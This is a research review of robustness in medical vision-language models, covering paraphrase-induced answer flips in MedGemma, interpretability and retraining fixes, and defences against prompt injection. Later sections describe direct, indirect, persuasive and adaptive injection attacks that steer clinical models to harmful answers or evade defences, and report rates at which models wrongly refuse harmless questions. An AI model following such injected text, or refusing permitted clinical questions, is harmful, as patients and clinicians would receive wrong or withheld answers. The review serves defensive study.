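The base models, StableLM (1.6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), are small and old. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) list a version of LLaVA-Med at 32% on OmniMedVQA, a benchmark compiled from 73 medical datasets, against 69% for MedGemma-4B and 78% for Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model. A stronger model may start with a smaller gap between wordings and so have less to gain. Repeating the experiment on the newer medical models that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested would show whether the contrastive loss still helps.

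### Adversarial training for images, but not yet for wordings

No published study seems to have trained a medical VLM on wordings that an attack found, although an attack like the one on ultrasound models could supply them. The closest work, *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), trains an attacker and a defender together, but it uses general-purpose models and altered images.

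Pramana and colleagues applied the min-max formula to a medical task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on about 71,000 OmniMedVQA questions, once normally and once on images that an attack had altered to raise the model's loss.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 92.8% | 82.3% |

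Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points and raised accuracy under attack by 56 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much more fragile under attack. If rewording affects models in the same way, a model could do well on RoMed's test and still fail badly when someone searches for wordings that it gets wrong. Pramana and colleagues did not test attacks on text, and they tested the adversarially trained model only with the type of image attack used in training.

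Adversarial training on wordings would be slower, because the attack has to write and test complete rewordings of each question. With 20 rewordings for each of 100,000 training questions, the model has to produce two million extra answers in a single pass, and the developer has to repeat the search as the model changes.

Faulty paraphrases found by a search would also do more harm in training than in a test, because training on them with the old answer would teach the model to overlook words like "absent". As the model improves, genuine failures become rarer and faulty paraphrases make up a larger share of what the search finds, so the check on meaning has to become stricter.

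## MedGemma: finding what flips the answer and retraining the model

Sadanandan and Behzadan tried to find out why MedGemma-4B changes its answer when a question is reworded. They traced these flips to a signal inside the model, then retrained a small part of the model to answer more consistently. Switching off the signal reduced flips, and so did retraining. But retraining worked slightly better away from where they had found the signal, and the version that flipped least also depended least on the X-ray.

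In one example, two questions about the same X-ray both ask whether there is fluid around the lung. "Is there pleural effusion?" gives a margin of 8.75, or a 99.98% probability of "Yes", while "Is pleural fluid present?" gives −0.625, or 35%. Flips usually start from a borderline answer, but this rewording changed a near-certain "Yes" to a weak "No".

### Looking inside the model

After each layer, MedGemma holds a list of 2,560 numbers for every token, and the next layer adds to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. The numbers are hard to interpret one by one because the model spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them by rewriting the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it in two steps:

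f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here x is the original list, and f holds one number, an activation, for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. The second step multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's own pattern, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the W's, the b's and the thresholds to minimise

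‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero activations),

so the autoencoder has to reproduce x accurately with few features, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The autoencoder that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for layer 17 has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active for any one token. Nobody decides in advance what a feature should mean. Researchers infer it from the inputs that activate it.

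McDougall and colleagues trained these autoencoders on text processed by Gemma 3, the general model behind MedGemma. To check that they still worked on MedGemma, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran 100 medical and 100 general text prompts through it, and the reconstructions captured 99.7% of the variation in both. This is good evidence that the autoencoders work on text, but weaker evidence that they work on prompts that include an X-ray.

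A feature that changes along with the answer could be a cause or a side effect, and activation patching can help tell which. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the method with two prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one internal state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, caution that the method has many subtleties, including the choice of what to measure.

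### Finding Feature 3818

Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 flips on MIMIC-CXR in which both answers were clear and software rated the two questions as almost identical in meaning. For each flip, they compared the layer-17 features at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Feature 3818 consistently showed one of the largest changes. In the pleural effusion pair, its value rose from 0 for the first wording to 268 for the second.

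They then removed this change from the model's internal state for the second wording and let the model carry on:

x_patched = x_second − (f_second − f_first) · d,

where f is the activation of Feature 3818 and d is its pattern. The margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0, which turned the answer back into "Yes". The patch recovered 2.625 of the 9.375 points that the margin had lost, or 28%, so most of the shift came from something else.

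In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan report the same test on all 158 flips. The patch recovered 44.8% of the margin shift on average and reversed 23 flips. It can recover much of the shift without reversing the flip, because the margin has to cross zero. If a rewording takes the margin from 3 to −3, recovering 44.8% of the shift leaves it at −0.3, so the answer is still "No". The patch recovered more than half of the shift in 62 cases and less than a quarter in 43. In most of those 43, the feature had changed little.

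The control tests are weaker than they look. In the pleural effusion pair, patching ten random features recovered an average of 8%, but the researchers had chosen them from features that barely changed between the two wordings, so patching them removed almost nothing. They also patched Feature 3818 in 158 pairs that did not flip, and the margin moved by only 0.03. But in a separate sample of 30 such pairs, the feature changed noticeably in just three, so a small effect was likely regardless of what the feature does. Subtracting an equally large change in a random direction would be a fairer comparison.

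It is also somewhat circular to choose a feature because it changes so much in 158 flips and then measure its effect on those same flips, so the 44.8% may be somewhat too high for new cases.

### Formal wording, or presence and absence?

Sadanandan and Behzadan give two accounts of what the feature responds to. In *PSF-Med*, they describe it as a signal of formal clinical wording that makes the model more cautious and so more likely to answer "No". In their retraining paper, they conclude that the feature separates questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out, and they reject a simple split between formal and casual language. They call both distinctions "register".

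Each account explains some of the published examples, and several fit neither.

| Question | Activation of Feature 3818 | Expected if it tracks formal wording | Expected if it tracks presence questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" | 0 | High | Low |
| "Does this show pneumothorax?" | 296 | Low | High |
| "Big heart?" | 23 | Low | High |
| "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" | 0 | High | High |
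| "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?" | 185 | Low | High |
| "Is there evidence of mass?" | 0 | High | High |
| "Can you see a tumor?" | 140 | Low | High |

The questions about nodules and masses are the hardest to explain with the formal-wording account, because the feature activates for the casual version but not the formal one. The pleural effusion pair is hard to explain with the other account, since both questions ask about presence but only one activates the feature. The two papers also report different scores for "Does this show X?", between 0 and 50 in *PSF-Med* and 296 in the retraining paper.

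Some answers also flip in the opposite direction to the one expected. MedGemma answered "No" to "Does this show atelectasis?" but "Yes" to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?", although the second wording is at least as formal and should have made the model more cautious.

Another problem with the presence account is that presence and exclusion questions have opposite correct answers, so a feature that told them apart would help the model answer correctly. It would not explain why the model flips its answer between two questions that both ask about presence.

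The evidence for both accounts is thin. The retraining paper's comparison of question types uses four prompts per type and a single X-ray, so the feature may also respond to the finding or the image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that split one concept between them and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Splitting could explain why Feature 3818 does not activate for some questions that seem to belong to its category. Google generally recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features, so repeating the analysis with a larger one would be a natural check.

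*PSF-Med* also tracks "Feature 3818" from layer 10 to layer 25 and finds that it is most active at layer 17. But Google's page for these autoencoders, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, offers a separate one for each layer, and feature 3818 in one autoencoder has no particular connection to feature 3818 in another. The comparison makes sense only if the researchers used the layer-17 autoencoder at every layer they compared, which they do not state.

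The patching result stands whatever the feature means, because subtracting the pattern still moves the margin. But the meaning matters for predicting which wordings an attacker would try and which questions the model will answer worse if a developer switches the feature off.

### Switching the feature off

Patching needs both wordings, but a hospital sees only the question that a doctor types. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore also tested clamping, which removes the feature's entire contribution from every prompt:

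x_clamped = x − f · d.

| | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (4,407 questions) | 15.6% | 10.8% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| PadChest (3,812 questions) | 42.4% | 33.8% | 69.1% | 67.6% |

Flips fell by a relative 31% on MIMIC-CXR and 20% on PadChest. On MIMIC-CXR, the model flipped on about 210 fewer questions but gave about 60 more wrong answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on which answers became wrong. If *PSF-Med* is right that the feature makes the model cautious, clamping it should push the model towards "Yes" and produce more false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure this.

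This experiment has a better control, in which clamping another feature with similar average activation left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%. The improvement therefore does not come from just any disturbance to the model. However, Feature 3818 is not unique, since clamping any one of the five features that changed most in the 158 flips cut the flip rate by 18% to 31%.

Clamping helped most with changes to how a question frames the presence of a finding, where flips fell from 28.4% to 17.6%, and least with synonyms, where they fell from 7.2% to 5.8%. Clamping adds 12 milliseconds to an answer that takes 624. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) reports a similar edit that reduces errors in radiology reports, which it describes as the first such use, but it does not cover paraphrases.

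### Why consistency alone makes the model say "yes"

Sadanandan and Behzadan's other approach was to retrain the model. Let p be the probability of "Yes" for the original question and p′ for the paraphrase, with margins m and m′. Their consistency loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖p′) = p log(p/p′) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

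This is zero only when p and p′ are equal. Its value depends on which of the two comes first, so the researchers average both directions to treat the wordings alike. Because log(p/(1 − p)) is the margin m, the average simplifies to

L_consistency = ½ (p − p′)(m − m′).

For the pleural effusion pair, this loss is ½ × 0.65 × 9.375, or about 3.05. Two confident "Yes" answers with margins of 8 and 5 give a loss of only 0.01, although the margins are far apart. A flip between margins of 0.2 and −0.3 gives a loss of just 0.03, so the average loss can be low even when many borderline answers flip. *Vernier* (2026), a study of how word choice affects causal reasoning in language models, makes the same point with a formula. If G is the average consistency loss and the probabilities of the two leading answers always differ by at least γ, the share of flips is at most √(2G)/γ. With G = 0.01 and γ =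 0.5, the limit is 28%. With the same G and γ = 0.05, it is above 100% and therefore rules nothing out.

The consistency loss does not depend on the correct answer. A model that answers "Yes" to every question with the same confidence always has p = p′, so its loss is zero, just like that of a model that reads every X-ray perfectly. Ignoring the input is easier to learn than reading X-rays. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma on this loss alone, it answered "Yes" to every question within one pass through the data, and its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%.

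They prevented this by adding the usual cross-entropy loss for the correct answer y, applied to both wordings:

L_accuracy = −log p(y) − log p′(y)

L = L_consistency + λ L_accuracy, with λ = 1.

When half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 95% now has an average loss of 3.05. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 95% has an average loss of only 0.10, so collapsing to one answer is no longer a good solution.

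Training with the accuracy loss alone is data augmentation. Sadanandan and Behzadan compare the combined loss with no training and with the consistency loss alone, but not with the accuracy loss alone, so how much the consistency term contributes is unclear. They mention that giving accuracy more weight in early experiments reduced the gain in consistency, which suggests that the consistency term has some effect.

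### Retraining 0.1% of the model

The researchers did not change MedGemma's existing parameters. They added a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing one:

W_new = W + (α/r) · BA.

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the size of the change. With r = 16, adapting a matrix of 2,560 by 2,560 numbers means training about 82,000 new numbers instead of 6.6 million. Sadanandan and Behzadan had found Feature 3818 at layer 17, so they put the adapter in layers 15 to 19, which gave 4.38 million trainable parameters. They did not change the image encoder, and they trained for three passes over 500 pairs of questions.

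| | MIMIC-CXR before | MIMIC-CXR after | PadChest before | PadChest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Mean difference between margins | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

On the 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, flips fell from 23 to 7. The published significance test treats the two results as if they came from different sets of questions, but a paired test supports the same conclusion. Even if none of the 7 remaining flips were among the original 23, a split as uneven as 23 to 7 would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

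The accuracy result is less certain. The model's correct answers fell from 133 to 130, and the test is too small to rule out a true loss of several points. The published counts also contain a small error, because no whole number of mistakes is consistent with the retrained model's 76 "Yes" answers, its 130 correct answers and the 79 questions whose correct answer is "yes".

The adapter was not trained on PadChest, so the drop in flips there suggests that the improvement carries over to another hospital's images. The figures are approximate, however. Neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 questions is a whole number, so the researchers may have averaged several runs or counted both wordings.

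The smaller margin differences are harder to interpret. If training shrank every margin to a fifth of its size, the average difference would also fall by 80%, but no answer would change. Flips did fall, so shrinking margins cannot be the whole explanation, but they could account for part of the 79.5% reduction on MIMIC-CXR. Comparing the average margin size before and after training would show whether they did.

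### Why the untrained model's flip rate keeps changing

The untrained MedGemma-4B flips its answer on 14% to 82% of questions, depending on the experiment. The highest rates come from *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which compared adapters by removing the image.

| Experiment | Questions (MIMIC-CXR / PadChest) | What counts as a flip | Flip rate (MIMIC-CXR / PadChest) |
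|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | 4,407 / 3,812 | Any paraphrase changes the written answer | 15.6% / 42.4% |
| Retraining | 158 / 250 | The margin changes sign between two wordings | 14.6% / 13.6% |
| Removing the image | 98 / 861 | Any paraphrase changes the answer | 42.9% / 81.7% |

The number of paraphrases probably explains much of the difference in flip rates on MIMIC-CXR. The retraining paper seems to use one paraphrase per question, while the image-removal test uses five. If each of five paraphrases independently had a 14.6% chance of causing a flip, 55% of questions would flip at least once. If flips were concentrated in fragile questions, that figure would be lower and closer to the observed 42.9%.

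The selection of questions also matters. The researchers call the 861 PadChest questions a "flip bank", which suggests they picked them for being unstable. The 250 in the retraining test are balanced, with half having the answer "yes". An earlier passage of the retraining paper describes a different test, with 200 pairs chosen because their margins were close to zero, but the results section reports on the 158 balanced questions.

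The drop from 14.6% to 4.4% is therefore meaningful as a comparison on the same questions, but 4.4% is not an estimate of how often answers would flip in a hospital.

### Early layers worked better than the targeted ones

If Feature 3818 had shown where to intervene, the adapter should have worked best in layers 15 to 19. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this on 355 validation questions.

| Layers with an adapter | Mean difference between margins |
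|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 9 (chosen at random) | 0.30 |
| All | 0.34 |
| 15 to 19 (targeted) | 0.38 |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

The randomly chosen layers, 5 to 9, are the most useful comparison because they are also a block of five, and they did slightly better than the targeted block. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that adapters in early layers stop the sensitivity from developing, while adapters in later layers have to correct it afterwards. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

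Earlier research makes the result less surprising. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, located a fact in a language model with where editing that fact worked best. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer one possible reason in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They followed two language models through fine-tuning and found that the components responsible for a task moved during training, so locations identified beforehand were soon out of date. Selecting layers may also be unnecessary. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), adapters spread over all layers usually outperformed adapters of the same total size in selected layers.

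The ranking of MedGemma's layers is uncertain. All the adapters eliminated every flip on the validation questions, so the researchers could rank them only by margin. They report no accuracy for this comparison, and a model that always answers "Yes" would have the smallest margin difference of all. The early adapter's size is also puzzling. The middle and late adapters have about 0.88 million parameters per layer. At that rate, an adapter covering layers 0 to 10 would have 9.6 million, but the paper lists 4.8 million. The early adapter may have had a lower rank or covered fewer layers than stated.

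There were no flips on the 355 validation questions, but the targeted adapter still flipped on 7 of the 158 test questions. If the two sets were equally hard, zero flips in 355 would be almost impossible. The validation questions must have been easier for the adapter, so they are a poor guide to how an early-layer adapter would do on new ones.

### Fewer flips, and less use of the X-ray

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the targeted adapter with a full adapter covering all 34 layers. They asked each question and its paraphrases with the X-ray, then asked the question again without the image.

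| MedGemma-4B | Flips, MIMIC-CXR | Same answer without the image, MIMIC-CXR | Flips, PadChest | Same answer without the image, PadChest | Accuracy, PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 42.9% | 55.1% | 81.7% | 42.9% | 42.3% |
| Targeted adapter | 20.4% | 65.3% | 43.6% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Full adapter | 4.1% | 80.6% | 23.8% | 78.5% | 41.5% |

The full adapter nearly eliminated flips on MIMIC-CXR, but it also made four in five answers independent of the image. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the MIMIC-CXR questions and "no" for the other half. If the image-independent answers were all "yes" or all "no", the model could have been right on at most 69% of the MIMIC-CXR questions.

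The researchers' headline figures make the change look larger. They count answers that are both consistent across wordings and unchanged without the image, which they call "Dangerous". On MIMIC-CXR, the share of these answers rose from 25.5% with no adapter to 58.2% with the targeted adapter and 78.6% with the full one. Much of this rise came from answers that already ignored the image becoming consistent. The share of answers that stayed the same without the image rose only from 55.1% to 65.3% with the targeted adapter, a difference of ten questions. Even a perfect model would keep 50% of its answers on this balanced set if it gave a fixed default answer without the image, so the targeted adapter's result is not alarming, though the full adapter's is harder to justify.

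On PadChest, the full adapter's accuracy was 41.5%, 30 points below the targeted adapter's and no better than the untrained model's. But these accuracies are a poor measure of how well the models read X-rays. Because every answer is "Yes" or "No", the published figures can be used to calculate how often each model would be right with no image, which is 98% of the time for the untrained model.

A model cannot diagnose a patient without the X-ray, so the questions themselves must reveal the answers. This could happen in the retraining paper's PadChest set, where a question like "Is there cardiomegaly?" comes from an image labelled with that finding, so its answer is "yes". The "no" answers come from images labelled as having no acute abnormality. If the researchers worded the questions for those images differently, a model could tell the answer from the wording alone. The targeted adapter may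 therefore be more accurate because it follows that pattern more often, and this may also explain the 3-point gain in the retraining test.

The same training had a different effect on LLaVA-Rad. Before training, the model flipped its answer on only 1.5% of PadChest questions, and nearly all its answers stayed the same without the image. After training, it flipped on 25.4%, but more of its answers depended on the X-ray. So training for consistency does not always make a model more consistent or make its answers less dependent on the image.

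Sadanandan and Behzadan propose, but have not tested, rewarding consistency only when the model's answer differs from the one it gives without an image. This would discourage the model from ignoring the image, but it would also not reward correct answers that match the one given without an image, which could be half of all correct answers on a balanced set. Training on pairs of X-rays with opposite findings would avoid this problem, because the model would have to change its answer when the finding changes.

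### What an attacker could still do

All of these tests use paraphrases written in advance. Nobody seems to have attacked the clamped or retrained model with wordings chosen to defeat it. After retraining, a paraphrase shifts the margin on MIMIC-CXR by 0.33 on average, but an attacker would look for the paraphrase that shifts it most.

An attacker with a copy of the model could try to get around clamping by looking for wordings that act through other features, since at least four others had a similar effect on flips. Retraining has no single weakness of this kind, but the adapter learned from only 500 pairs, and the retrained model still flipped on 7 of 158 questions even though nobody had searched for wordings that would make it fail.

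A fair test would run a search like the one used on ultrasound models against the original model and each adapter, with the same number of attempts for each. Clinicians would check the successful wordings. The test should also include X-rays with the opposite finding. Ideally, another group would run it, because the same two researchers built the benchmark, identified the feature and trained the adapters. The largest MIMIC-CXR test for which they report an adapter's accuracy has 158 questions.

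## Screening and rewriting questions before the model sees them

A hospital that rents access to a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but can still control which prompts reach it. Input screening checks each prompt before it reaches the model and blocks, flags or cleans it. Prompt normalisation rewrites every question into one fixed form. Screening can work against injected instructions because they add foreign text to the prompt. Since an adversarial paraphrase only rewords the question, normalisation is the more promising defence against it, although the rewritten question can lose details the doctor needs.

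### Why filters struggle with paraphrases

A filter needs a property that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. "Is there any sign of pneumothorax?" is a legitimate clinical question that causes harm only when a particular model gets it wrong for a particular X-ray. Changes of framing like this one are among the riskiest rewordings in PSF-Med, but they flip the model's answer 25% to 35% of the time, so a filter that blocked them all would stop two or three harmless questions for each flip it prevented.

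A subtler filter could measure how much a question differs from a standard wording. Language models can turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a language model trained on clinical text to compare the embeddings of original questions and their paraphrases. The average similarity was 0.966 for pairs whose answers flipped and 0.969 for pairs whose answers did not. The correlation between similarity and flipping was −0.09, so similarity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in flips.

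If the similarities of flipped and stable pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and one pair in ten flips, that correlation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. A filter set to flag 2% of the stable pairs would catch about 4% of the flips. The entropy of the model's answer predicted flips much better (AUROC 0.82), but it is available only after the model has answered.

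The researchers discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.90 when they built the benchmark, which may have weakened the correlation. They also report a correlation of 0.89 between distance and flip rate across five types of rewording, but their published averages give about 0.79. That correlation depends entirely on negation, which has both the largest distance and the highest flip rate. Among the other four types, the flip rate falls slightly as distance increases.

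Filters that look for odd language can flag legitimate questions, because doctors in a hurry write oddly. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes a detector for chatbots used in clinical training. The detector wrongly flagged casual, mistyped and unfinished messages, such as "Jimmy you have any kind". A similar filter could flag a doctor who types "PTX?" beside an X-ray.

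### Rewriting every question into one template

Normalisation rewrites questions in a standard form, which avoids the need to decide which wordings are dangerous. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a dictionary of 14 findings and their synonyms to turn each question into "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" For example, "Big heart?" and "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" both become "Is cardiomegaly present in this chest radiograph?" They tested this on MedGemma-4B, alone and with feature clamping, which switches off the internal signal they had linked to flipped answers.

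| | Flips, MIMIC-CXR | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Flips, PadChest | Accuracy, PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Normalisation | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Normalisation and clamping | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

On the 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions, normalisation removed flips on about 140 and added about 26 wrong answers. With clamping as well, the model flipped on about 280 fewer questions and gave about 93 more wrong answers. The effects of the two methods partly overlap, since the observed flip rates are slightly higher than the 8.6% on MIMIC-CXR and 28.1% on PadChest expected if the effects were independent.

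If a normaliser rewrote every wording of a question as the same sentence, and the model always picked its most probable answer, the answer would never flip. The remaining flips (12.4%) therefore come from wordings that the normaliser failed to rewrite as the same sentence.

The dictionary found no match in 12% of cases and left those questions unchanged. If each case is a whole question with all its paraphrases, 12% is too small to account for every remaining flip. But the misses could affect many more questions if each case is a single wording. With an original and four paraphrases per question, and misses spread at random, the dictionary would miss at least one wording in 47% of questions. An attacker would look for these gaps, such as a synonym or misspelling missing from the dictionary.

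Even a perfect normaliser would make answers consistent, but not necessarily correct. In the earlier pleural effusion example, the wording "Is pleural fluid present?" changed the model's answer from a near-certain "Yes" to a weak "No", and the template has the same "Is … present" form. If the template leads the model to a wrong answer on a particular X-ray, every doctor who asks about that finding gets the same wrong answer, and rephrasing the question no longer reveals the problem.

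### What a fixed template leaves out

Suppose a doctor asks, "Has the left pneumothorax grown since yesterday?" The template turns this into "Is pneumothorax present in this chest radiograph?" and drops the side, the change in size and the earlier scan. If the pneumothorax has shrunk but not disappeared, the rewrite changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes". The doctor could then conclude that the patient is getting worse, even though the model answered the rewritten question correctly.

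The following invented examples show other details that a rule could lose if it extracted only the name of the finding.

| Doctor's question | What the template drops | When the correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there an effusion on the right?" | The side | The only effusion is on the left |
| "Is there a large effusion?" | The severity | The effusion is small |
| "Is there a new nodule?" | The comparison with an earlier scan | The nodule was already there last year |
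| "Can pneumothorax be ruled out?" | The reversal of the question | The lungs are clearly normal |

Synonyms cause errors that are harder to notice. The dictionary maps "collapsed lung" to pneumothorax, so a doctor who uses the term to mean atelectasis would get a consistent answer about a different condition.

The template suits the PadChest part of the revised benchmark, where every question asks whether a finding is present. In the MIMIC-CXR part, only 29% of questions ask this. The rest include questions about where a finding is or which view the X-ray shows, and the template cannot express these.

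A language model could rewrite questions more flexibly and keep the side, severity and time. But it may also respond differently to different wordings, so it could turn two paraphrases into different questions. Because it has to read the attacker's text to rewrite it, an instruction hidden in the prompt could also mislead it, and the medical model would then receive a clean-looking question with the wrong meaning.

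### Removing injected instructions

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested rewriting and three other defences against prompt injection. Its benchmark covers tasks such as dosing and triage and contains no images. A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the user's message, while an indirect attack puts it in a document that the system retrieves to help it answer.

One defence is a stricter system prompt that tells the model to put its operator's instructions above anything in the documents. Two others use the same small language model, one to remove instructions from the user's message and the other to clean the documents. The fourth combines both kinds of cleaning. Another AI judged the replies of 13 models for clinical harm on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the share of replies from five of these models that were rated 3 or 4, meaning they could cause serious harm. The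 last two columns show the share of harmless questions that the models wrongly refused.

| Model | Direct attack, no defence | Direct attack, message cleaned | Indirect attack, no defence | Indirect attack, combined defence | Wrong refusals, no defence | Wrong refusals, combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 50.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 68.7% | 37.5% | 34.4% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
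| MedGemma-4B | 88.1% | 73.1% | 21.9% | 18.8% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 64.2% | 26.6% | 9.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 89.6% | 53.1% | 37.5% | 16.0% | 33.6% |

Cleaning the message reduced the rate of serious harm from direct attacks by 3 to 18 percentage points in all 13 models, but no model's rate fell below 50%. The rate for GPT-5.5, which the researchers added in July, fell from 62.7% to 50.7%. Results for indirect attacks were mixed. The combined defence cut MedGemma-27B's rate by almost two thirds. Meditron-70B also improved, but it refused twice as many harmless questions.

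These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted unreadable verdicts. The judge's output did not follow the required format in 27% of cases, and the main results count all of these as harmful. For MedGemma-4B under direct attack without a defence, the published figures imply that the judge rated 18 of 67 replies as seriously harmful and gave an unreadable verdict on 41. Even if every readable verdict is right, the true rate of seriously harmful replies could be anywhere from 27% to 88%. A defence could also appear to work simply because the judge produced fewer unreadable verdicts.

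Rewriting backfired with Llama-3.1-8B in 14 cases, where the model gave a safe reply to the original message and a harmful one to the cleaned version. The small model that did the cleaning had removed the description of the patient and left the malicious instruction exposed. Lee and colleagues describe the cleaning defences as diagnostic tools, not as protection ready for a hospital.

### Checking judgements against the patient's findings

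An attacker can add text that doesn't look like an instruction, such as a false note citing expert consensus for the wrong treatment. Such a note resembles what doctors write every day. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested eight attacks on text-based medical systems in October 2026, two that used instructions and six that used persuasion. PromptGuard 2, a detector from Meta, stopped both instruction attacks completely, but the persuasive attacks succeeded as often as they did without it.

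The researchers' own defence ignores where a sentence came from and asks whether the patient's findings support it. After the system gives a first answer, the defence works in four steps:

1. A small language model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
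3. Otherwise, the larger model compares every judgement with the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The defence deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

Sakib and colleagues tested this on 591 MedQA exam questions. They used single models and two systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, in which several AI agents discuss a case. An attack succeeds when the system switches from the correct answer to the wrong answer the attacker chose. PromptArmor, the strongest existing defence in the comparison, uses a language model to find and delete injected text.

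| System | Attack success, no defence | With PromptArmor | With judgement checks | Accuracy without attack, before and after adding the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9% / 90.5% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3% / 89.0% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4% / 90.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2% / 82.9% |
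| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4% / 81.2% |

The defence works because models can often detect a bad claim when they check it separately. When Qwen or Llama had followed the injected text, the same model rejected that text 84% to 89% of the time when asked to compare it with the findings. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar gap in web browsing. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction on a page, it also flagged the page as an attack in a separate test.

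Traces of an injection can also remain inside the model when its answer looks harmless. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), an injection made Gemma 3 leave disease out of its answers about medical text. A judge that read only the answers detected the injection in 2 of 50 cases, while one that read a verbal description of the model's internal state detected it in 49. This monitoring requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial service would not normally have.

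Adaptive attacks weakened the judgement checks considerably. Sakib and colleagues used knowledge of the defence to design three attacks, each aimed at a different step. These succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases with the defence and 19% to 52% without it. Another attacker did not know about the defence but could rewrite the injected text up to five times after seeing the system's answer. It succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. An attacker that knew about the defence and could also rewrite the text might succeed more often.

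The checks also delete good advice when the model lacks the knowledge to confirm it. On the hardest set of questions, MDAgents with Qwen scored 37% on its own and 83% with a true note that supported the correct answer. The defence lowered that 83% to 52%. It is most likely to remove a specialist's opinion on the questions that are hardest for the model, where that opinion is most useful.

This method would be hard to transfer to a medical VLM. It assumes the written findings are correct, but with an X-ray the model has to determine the findings from the image. If the same model had to check a note against the image, a poor reading of the image would make the check unreliable. The method also doesn't defend against paraphrases, because it checks only the record and not the user's question.

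### Refusing legitimate questions

Defences can also make models refuse questions they should answer. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2025), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, studied this in two versions of LLaVA-Med. To get the models to refuse harmful requests about medical images, such as requests for help with insurance fraud, they inserted a few AI-written examples before each question. In each example, an assistant refuses a harmful request. The model copies this pattern, so it needs no retraining.

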